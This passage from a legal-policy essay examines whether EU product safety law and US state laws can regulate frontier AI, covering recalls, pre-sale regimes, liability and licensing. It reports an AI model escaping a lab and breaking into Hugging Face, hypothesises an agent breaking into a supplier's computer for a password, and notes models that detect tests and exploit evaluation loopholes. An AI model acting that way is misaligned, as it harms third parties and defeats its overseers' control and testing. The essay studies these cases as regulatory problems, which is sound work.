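Recalling a model that runs on its provider's servers would mean cutting off access in the EU, which the provider could do within hours. This would be faster and more complete than recalling a physical product such as a toaster. But if people have downloaded a model, the provider has no way to delete their copies.

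If a model has never been released, there is nothing to withdraw or recall. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says the AI Office has the powers it needs, but he describes the power of recall as applying to "dangerous models placed on the EU market". The Commission could still threaten to act against a laboratory's other products. But unless a released model had the same flaw, switching off ChatGPT in Europe because of an experiment in California would deprive many users of it without making the experiment safer.

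Another weakness, according to Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, is that a provider can say it has fixed the problem or now uses a different model. Pandit considers it more important to prevent the next incident and suggests that regulators could restrict models' internet access until their providers have solved the safety problems. Article 93 allows the Commission to demand measures that reduce risk if its evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Such an order would suit an escape better than a recall would, but it too depends on the Act applying to the model.

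### Laws that apply before sale

Other fields regulate the research stage because the research itself can hurt people.

| Law | What must happen before any sale |
|---|---|
| EU Clinical Trials Regulation (2014) | Authorities must authorise a trial, after an ethical review, before anyone receives the medicine |
| EU directive on genetically modified micro-organisms (2009) | A laboratory must assess the risks, contain the organisms and notify the authority; the riskiest work needs consent |
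| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers must assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models |
| Illinois's frontier AI law (2026) | Large frontier developers must undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

AI testing differs from a clinical trial, which exposes people who have agreed to take part and which a sponsor can describe fully in advance. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test. Requiring a permit for every test would also be impractical when one company can review more than 141,000 test runs.

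The law on genetically modified micro-organisms is a better template, and it fits the Commission's comparison with an escaped virus. It sorts work into four classes of risk and requires stricter containment for each higher class. A laboratory must notify the authority before it first uses its premises for such work, and it must report accidents immediately. A similar law for AI could require laboratories to get approval for the test environment instead of for each test. Inspectors would check whether agents can reach the internet from that environment before the laboratory runs its most capable models in it.

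Such a law would have a territorial limit, because the EU can inspect a laboratory in Grenoble but not one in San Francisco. Placing on the market is a useful trigger because it gives the EU authority over foreign companies that want European customers. American law mainly governs what happens inside American laboratories, which is why the state laws matter here.

California's SB 53 applies to a developer once it starts training a frontier model, and it expressly mentions internal use. Large developers must regularly send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Illinois includes development among the activities that bring a company under its law. However, as Zhang points out, the main duties in both states to publish information about a model begin when the developer deploys a new or substantially modified model.

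Neither law requires a permit before a dangerous test. California's reporting duty also has a high threshold. A developer must report loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. If nobody is hurt, the developer generally has to report only if the model deceived it in a way that substantially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so it might not have required a report.

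## Can product safety law reach the risks of frontier models?

Unreleased models are only one reason to doubt that product safety law suits the most capable AI. A sceptic could combine the main reasons into a single argument:

1. A product is legally safe or unsafe only in relation to its intended and reasonably foreseeable use.
2. A general-purpose model has no bounded set of uses.
3. Product safety law deals with harm that investigators can trace to a product, but the worst frontier risks involve criminals, AI systems that act on their own, or effects on society as a whole.
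4. A company can show conformity only with measurable requirements, and nobody knows how to measure these risks.
5. Legal duties begin when a company first supplies a product, but a model can cause harm earlier.

Therefore, product safety law cannot reach the risks of frontier models.

The claim that product safety law cannot reach the risks of frontier models needs premises about limits that any product safety law would have. Premises about the current rules support only the weaker conclusion that the law does not reach those risks now, because legislators could change the rules.

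### Intended and foreseeable use

The first premise is correct for consumer products and high-risk AI. But it supports the sceptic's conclusion only if we also assume that nobody can reasonably foresee how criminals will use a frontier model.

Published test results make it hard for some AI companies to claim that nobody could have foreseen attempts at the gravest kinds of misuse. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies tested new models before release in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards.

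The sceptic can reply that tests may miss dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. People can also make a model more capable after its release. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways: letting the model compute for longer before it answers, connecting it to tools and other programs, and combining it with restricted assets, such as classified data, that its developer never had. With one technique of the first type, a small model that anyone can download performed as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. Goemans and colleagues conclude that developers cannot predict every use of their models.

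This reply shows that foresight has limits, but the law does not require it to be perfect. A machine designer must expect workers to bypass a guard but need not predict which tool they will use. Similarly, a laboratory can expect criminals to connect its model to hacking software even if it cannot predict exactly how.

The first premise therefore does not exclude deliberate misuse. The main obstacle is that Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse, applies only to high-risk systems. Legislators chose this limit, but their ban on AI-generated intimate images covers any AI system.

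### Unlimited uses

Safety engineers have the most sympathy for the second premise. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, recommends that developers define an "operational design domain" before they assess safety. The term comes from automated driving and means the conditions engineers designed a system to operate in. A car's domain might be dry motorways in daylight at up to 80 km/h. Engineers can then list the hazards within these limits, test for them, and make the car hand control to the driver when it starts to snow. General-purpose models have no such limits, and Khlaaf argues that the number of applications has made evaluating their safety "intractable".

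According to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), safety considerations are mandatory for certification in aviation, and several regulatory frameworks now use operational design domains, which specify the conditions a system is designed to operate in. Experts usually write these domains by hand, but the paper presents a mathematical method for deriving them from data.

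In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. Dobbe argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its users and their procedures, so a model cannot be safe in isolation. A facial recognition model can work perfectly and still help a government persecute a minority. Pilots may be able to fly safely with a weather model that is often wrong, because they receive new measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes.

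These arguments count strongly against any general statement that a model is safe, but less against narrower statements. To judge how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon, a laboratory does not need to know how many other users want poems or tax advice. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models takes this approach by naming four risks that every signatory must assess. Such a list covers only dangers that someone has thought of, but the same is true of the hazard list for a lift.

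A model with a limited set of uses would not necessarily be safe either. Qureshi and colleagues consider the protein model ESM3 a possible source of systemic risk, even though it has a narrow range of tasks.

Providers can also limit what a system is able to do, whatever people use it for. Nannini and colleagues say that the basic task for the provider of an AI agent is to make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They also discuss using controls outside the model to enforce limits on an agent's privileges. For example, an agent that handles refunds could have permission only to read orders and pay out up to €100. The payment system would block a larger sum even if a customer persuaded the agent to pay it.

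Such limits matter because a model given a narrow purpose can still act in unexpected ways. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. A later version, at the offices of the Wall Street Journal, lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A firm spending limit would have contained the losses even if no one had foreseen these specific mistakes.

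Some agents will not fit within any such limits. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Under product law, nobody may sell a product that cannot meet the requirements. The same ban will cover these agents once the high-risk rules apply.

The second premise is therefore true of a bare model and of a general assistant with few restrictions. Its truth depends on how companies design and sell AI, which they can change.

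### Criminals, autonomous agents and society

The third premise combines three kinds of risk that product law treats very differently.

Harm from a criminal's use of a model is not beyond product law merely because a person chose to cause it. Product law already protects bystanders who never bought the product, and it requires the maker of a connected heater to consider hackers. But hackers attack the heater, whereas a terrorist who consults a chatbot uses it in the normal way to hurt other people. Khlaaf explains that safety engineering protects the surroundings from a system, while security engineering protects a system from hostile surroundings. The terrorist's case has elements of both, and the general clauses of product law were not written for it. Legislators had to add a specific ban on intimate images to cover a comparable case. Current product law therefore mostly does not reach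 criminal misuse, but this limit is not necessarily permanent.

An agent that acts on its own is much closer to an ordinary defective product. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair its website, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computer to get a password. The agent has malfunctioned without any criminal being involved, like a robot lawnmower that leaves the garden and destroys the neighbour's flowers.

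Product law may even suit such cases better than the vocabulary of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human goals and values. Khlaaf objects that AI developers often equate safety with a system doing what its makers intended. In safety engineering, harm to others counts even when the system works as intended. Khlaaf's example is an automated car whose system requirement is to move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if doing so would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The car could meet the first requirement while violating the second. Similarly, the website agent may have done exactly what its owner wanted, even though the supplier's password was stolen.

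Tracing the harm is difficult when several companies' agents act together. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and well-defined roles for the companies involved. If a buyer's agent, a seller's agent and a bank's agent together cause a fraudulent payment, each provider may be able to show its own product worked normally. Better logs would help trace the fraud, but they would not settle who should have prevented it.

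Harm to society as a whole is the hardest for product law to reach. Goemans and colleagues describe effects that appear only when many people use AI, such as failures that spread between agents in financial markets. No test of a single model can predict these effects.

The EU's emissions limits for new cars are a partial counterexample to the third premise, because they are a product rule against a collective harm. One car's exhaust harms hardly anyone, but the exhaust of millions of cars pollutes a city. The rule works because exhaust adds up and engineers can measure it in grams per kilometre. Nobody has found a comparable unit for an AI model's contribution to a financial crash or to a loss of trust in elections, so the third premise largely holds for these risks.

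### Measuring rare and severe harm

The lack of measurements affects more than frontier models. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework for regulating AI defines "acceptable risk" in measurable terms or specifies how to verify compliance technically.

Aviation and medicine seem to show that regulators can handle harms too rare to observe in advance. The usual certification target for large passenger aircraft is less than about one catastrophic system failure per billion flight hours. No manufacturer can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers combine the known failure rates of individual parts and install backups that fail independently of one another.

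The same calculation shows why the method is hard to transfer to AI. Suppose a chatbot has two safeguards, and each misses one dangerous request in 10,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same request once in 100 million cases (10,000 × 10,000). But if a request that gets past one safeguard has a one in ten chance of getting past the other, perhaps because both rely on similar models, both fail once in 100,000 cases, a thousand times as often.

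Hardware parts often fail at random, for example because of wear. Khlaaf points out that software failures are systematic, because they come from the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. Khlaaf therefore considers the hardware techniques unsuitable for AI. Aviation relies mainly on strict rules for how engineers specify, write and test its software. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that developers discover a frontier model's capabilities after training instead of defining them beforehand, so these rules also transfer poorly to frontier models.

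Clinical trials of medicines can miss rare side effects. If a side effect occurs at rate *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in a trial of *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 3/*p*. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the side effect is rarer than about one in 1,000. Regulators approve medicines knowing this limit, and they keep monitoring patients afterwards.

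Testing works quite well for some AI harms. To show that its assistant gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than one in a million conversations, a laboratory would need about three million realistic test conversations without a failure. Automated testing makes that possible, although the laboratory would still need a reliable way to judge the answers.

Estimating risk from a sample of results works badly for deliberate attacks, because attackers do not choose their requests at random. A model can give three million harmless responses in testing and still fail every time someone uses a trick that nobody tried. Medicine regulators can also change course after the first few patients are injured, but after a biological attack it would be too late.

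Some developers respond with safety cases, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines as structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. For frontier AI, they typically rely on evidence of inability, meaning that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm. This kind of argument is the easiest to test, but it no longer holds once a model becomes capable enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* warns that numerical thresholds are often incomplete or depend on context, because different instructions, tools and working methods can change a model's risks considerably.

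EU law allows safety requirements without numbers. The safety rules for lifts do not specify what deceleration would harm passengers, and the Code lets AI laboratories describe a risk as "moderate". But such judgements need an agreed way to tell good evidence from bad, which lift engineers have and nobody yet has for the gravest risks of frontier models.

This is the sceptic's strongest objection, because legislators cannot remove the problem by rewriting a definition. But it applies to other legal approaches as well as product law. An authority licensing frontier models would need the same evidence, and so would a court deciding whether a laboratory had been careless.

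### Duties that begin at sale

The fifth premise is mostly right about the AI Act's duties for models, although the European Commission disputes how far it applies to the incidents of summer 2026. It also plainly reflects a choice in how the Act was drafted. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover internal use, with fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

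If product safety law applied to laboratories before there was anything to sell, it would still keep much of its content, including the concepts of hazard, residual risk and a responsible provider. A sceptic could reasonably object to calling this product safety law, but the name matters less than whether the rules work.

The EU could also keep sale as the trigger but require a laboratory that wanted to sell a model in Europe to show that it had tested the model in a secure environment, wherever in the world it did so. EU medicines law similarly requires a company that relies on foreign clinical trials to show that they met equivalent ethical standards. Such a rule would give the EU some influence over laboratories in San Francisco, but it would not reach a laboratory that never releases its model.

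### Whether the conclusion follows

These premises do not show that product safety law cannot reach the risks of frontier models. A law focused on foreseeable use can still cover criminal use, applying the law at the point of sale is a policy choice, and providers can set boundaries for many systems built on general-purpose models. The lack of reliable measurements and the effects of many models on society are deeper problems, but any other kind of regulation would also have to deal with them.

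The parts of EU law modelled most closely on product safety currently cover few of the most serious risks from frontier models. The AI Act covers more of them through its separate chapter on general-purpose models, which sets duties according to a model's capabilities. But that chapter only partly covers unreleased models, and it is poorly suited to harm that many models cause together.

The sceptic's argument also treats frontier risks as if they were all alike. Three cases show how different they are:

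- A manufacturer sells a household gas boiler in which a language model controls the burner. No independent device cuts off the gas.
- A laboratory offers consumers a general chatbot, which gives someone useful help in planning a biological attack.
- A software company sells businesses an agent that repairs software. While looking for a missing password, the agent breaks into another company's computers, although nobody asked it to.

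Suppose that each system uses a general-purpose model with systemic risk and that the high-risk rules for regulated products, due in August 2028, already apply.

| Legal notion | Boiler | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Heating a home | Helping with everyday tasks; the terms of service forbid weapons | Repairing software |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | A resident tells the model to ignore a warning | The attack, if tests showed that the model could help | None; the break-in is a risk of intended use |
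| Harm | Carbon monoxide poisons the household | Disease kills people who never used the chatbot | Another company loses data |
| Estimate of the risk | Difficult, but much easier with an independent cut-off | Very uncertain, since it depends on who tries and how skilled they are | Test runs help, but the agent may behave differently in tests |
| Safe product | No, unless the manufacturer can show that the model keeps combustion safe | Unclear whether the definition covers a user's crime against others | Consumer law does not cover a product only for businesses |
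| Safety component | Yes, because its failure could kill | No | No |
| High-risk AI system | Yes, because gas appliance law requires a notified body | Not because of this risk | No, because repairing software is not a listed use |
| Acceptable residual risk | Article 9(5) requires it | The laboratory sets its own limit under the Code | The laboratory sets a limit for the model; Article 9 requires none for the agent |
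| Harmonised standards | Available for gas safety, mostly unfinished for AI | None for systemic risk | None for systemic risk |
| Conformity assessment | A notified body examines the boiler | None; under the Code, the laboratory tests the model, usually with outside evaluators | None for the agent; the laboratory tests the model |
| Placing on the market | First supply of the boiler | First supply of the chatbot or its model | First supply of the agent; disputed if it escapes while its model is still unreleased |
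| Provider | The manufacturer for the control system, the laboratory for the model | The laboratory for both | The software company for the agent, the laboratory for the model |
| Systemic risk | No, an accident in one home is too small | Yes, one of the Code's four specified risks | Possibly, if such break-ins could happen on a large scale |
| Official remedy | Repair or recall | The Commission can require safeguards or restrict the model | The Commission can act on the model if the risk is systemic |
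| Product Liability Directive | Injured residents can claim | Victims must prove that a defect contributed to the attack | A company cannot claim; other laws may help |

Product law works well for the boiler, even though the model inside it may be as capable as the one in the chatbot. The model's ability to write poetry or discuss chemistry hardly matters if the only thing it controls is a gas valve. Dobbe recommends simpler models for many safety-critical tasks and would probably still question the design. The law also gives the manufacturer a reason to choose a simpler design, because it is far easier to show that a conventional controller is safe.

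The chatbot's risk falls almost entirely under the chapter on general-purpose models. If its model were below the compute threshold and the Commission had not designated it, almost no specific duties would apply, even if the chatbot gave the attacker the same help.

The law leaves a less obvious gap in the case of the agent. The software company decides which tools and passwords the agent can use, but it has no duty under Article 9, because repairing software is not a high-risk use. The laboratory must assess its model's systemic risks, but it may not know what access the software company has granted. Goemans and colleagues recommend regulating the systems companies build on frontier models and the tasks people delegate to agents, as well as the models themselves. A modest version of this would apply the AI Act's rules on risk management, logging and human oversight to any agent that can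 change things on other people's computers, whatever its intended purpose.

### Is the model chapter still product safety law?

Legal scholars disagree about what kind of law the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models is. In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, Kaminski and Selbst (2025) describe the Act's core as product safety law but say the chapter on general-purpose models only imitates some product safety concepts and uses different institutions and enforcement. They point out that conformity assessment, the central procedure of the high-risk rules, does not apply to general-purpose models.

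Others see more continuity. Smuha regards the Act as essentially product safety law and the rules for models as a late addition to it. The text gives this view some support. The chapter applies to providers, imposes duties that begin when a model is placed on the market, and includes powers of withdrawal and recall. It also gives a presumption of conformity to model providers who follow harmonised standards, which Kaminski and Selbst find odd because the Act does not require a conformity assessment for models.

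Both descriptions are partly right, and the choice between them could affect how courts interpret the chapter. A judge who sees it as product law will probably give great weight to whether a model was on the market, while one who sees it as a law against large-scale risks may be more willing to accept the Commission's argument that a model which escapes from a laboratory has already affected the market.

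### Scholars who find the product template a poor fit

Much of the legal criticism concerns fundamental rights rather than catastrophes. Lasmar Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the Act as a hybrid of two EU legal traditions, product safety and the protection of fundamental rights. They warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two. They analyse the Act through three themes from research on law and technology: the pacing problem (technology changes faster than law), the "regulatory lens" (how lawmakers frame a technology influences the problems they notice), and institutional path dependence (institutions tend to keep working as they always have).

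Lawmakers who see AI as a product tend to look for a manufacturer, a use and a moment of sale. This may explain why the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, although companies were already developing them.

Kaminski and Selbst use Finland as an example of the institutional problem. Finland chose its Transport and Communications Agency as one of the authorities that enforce the Act, and inspectors with long experience of product safety may know little about discrimination. Unlike the EU's data protection law, the Act also does not let people sue providers when their rights are violated, so fewer disputes about rights under the Act may reach the EU's Court of Justice.

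The EU's Product Liability Directive covers software, so Kaminski and Selbst overstate the problem when they write that the EU has no harmonised product liability law to support the Act. Their criticism holds only for harms outside the directive, such as discrimination.

Other scholars doubt that standards can certify respect for rights at all. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* argues that violations depend too much on context and that only a court can establish them. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) is less pessimistic. It notes that methods for managing risks to rights are less mature than those for health and safety, and recommends that regulators learn quickly from experience.

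A defender of the Act could reply that it was never meant to replace courts. An essay on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the acceptance of residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights" and recommends reading the Act that way. On this view, the high-risk rules reduce the number of violations, and other laws give victims a remedy. This division of labour is sensible if victims can find out what happened to them.

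The criticism about rights is only partly relevant to catastrophic risks. A pandemic threatens life and health, which product law has always protected. The difficulties are evidence and scale, and a law centred on individual rights would not improve the evidence.

### Liability instead of safety rules

During the final negotiations on the AI Act, Kretschmer and colleagues proposed making liability the main way to regulate AI (*The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, 2023). In their view, product safety law works backwards from possible harms to measures that prevent them, which becomes extremely complicated for a technology with so many uses. Liability would give companies a reason to know what data their systems used and how to retrain them after a violation.

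The proposal divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to how often people use a system and where the potential harm comes from. It distinguishes external changes, such as shifts in a society's habits after training, from strategic changes, such as people feeding a system false data to influence its results.

Liability has an advantage for general-purpose models because a court can examine a single harmful event without anyone having listed all possible uses beforehand. Liability also gives companies an incentive to look for dangers that regulators have missed.

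Liability is much weaker against catastrophes. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of compensation adds little deterrence once the possible damage far exceeds the company's value. A victim may also be unable to prove that the harm would not have happened without a particular model, particularly if the attacker used several. Liability works best for harm that is frequent and moderate enough for courts to build up experience, such as harm from dangerous chatbot advice. It can support safety rules for frontier models but is a poor replacement for them.

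### Licensing before release or training

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission from a public authority. Kaminski and Selbst quote Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), who compare the New Legislative Framework with the regulation of medicines. Under the framework, the manufacturer normally assesses its own product, whereas a medicines authority makes its own assessment before it approves a drug.

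Some people in the industry have supported the idea. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told US senators that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. Earlier that year, scientists and industry figures had signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Kretschmer and colleagues write that the pause was meant to give time for safety protocols that would make such systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Although a pause differs from a licence, both proposals share the idea that a developer should have to justify going ahead.

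The main attraction of licensing is this shift in the burden of proof. Under the Code, a laboratory decides whether its own model is safe enough and informs the Commission, which may object later. A licensing system would instead block release until an official with no commercial interest in the model was satisfied that it was safe enough. The case for licensing is strongest where a mistake could be irreversible, because checks after release can come too late.

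The main objection is that the official would have as little evidence as the laboratory, and probably less expertise. An overcautious authority could block useful models for years, and a weak one could give dangerous models official approval. Medicines authorities can rely on clinical trials with agreed methods, but frontier AI has no equivalent so far.

The risks a licence covers would also depend on when it is required. A licence for release would cover the chatbot that helps a terrorist but not an unreleased model that escapes during testing. A licence for training or for high-risk tests would cover both, but the EU could enforce it directly only against laboratories in Europe. For laboratories elsewhere, the EU could make access to the European market depend on how they had tested their models, and a better-drafted product law could do much the same.
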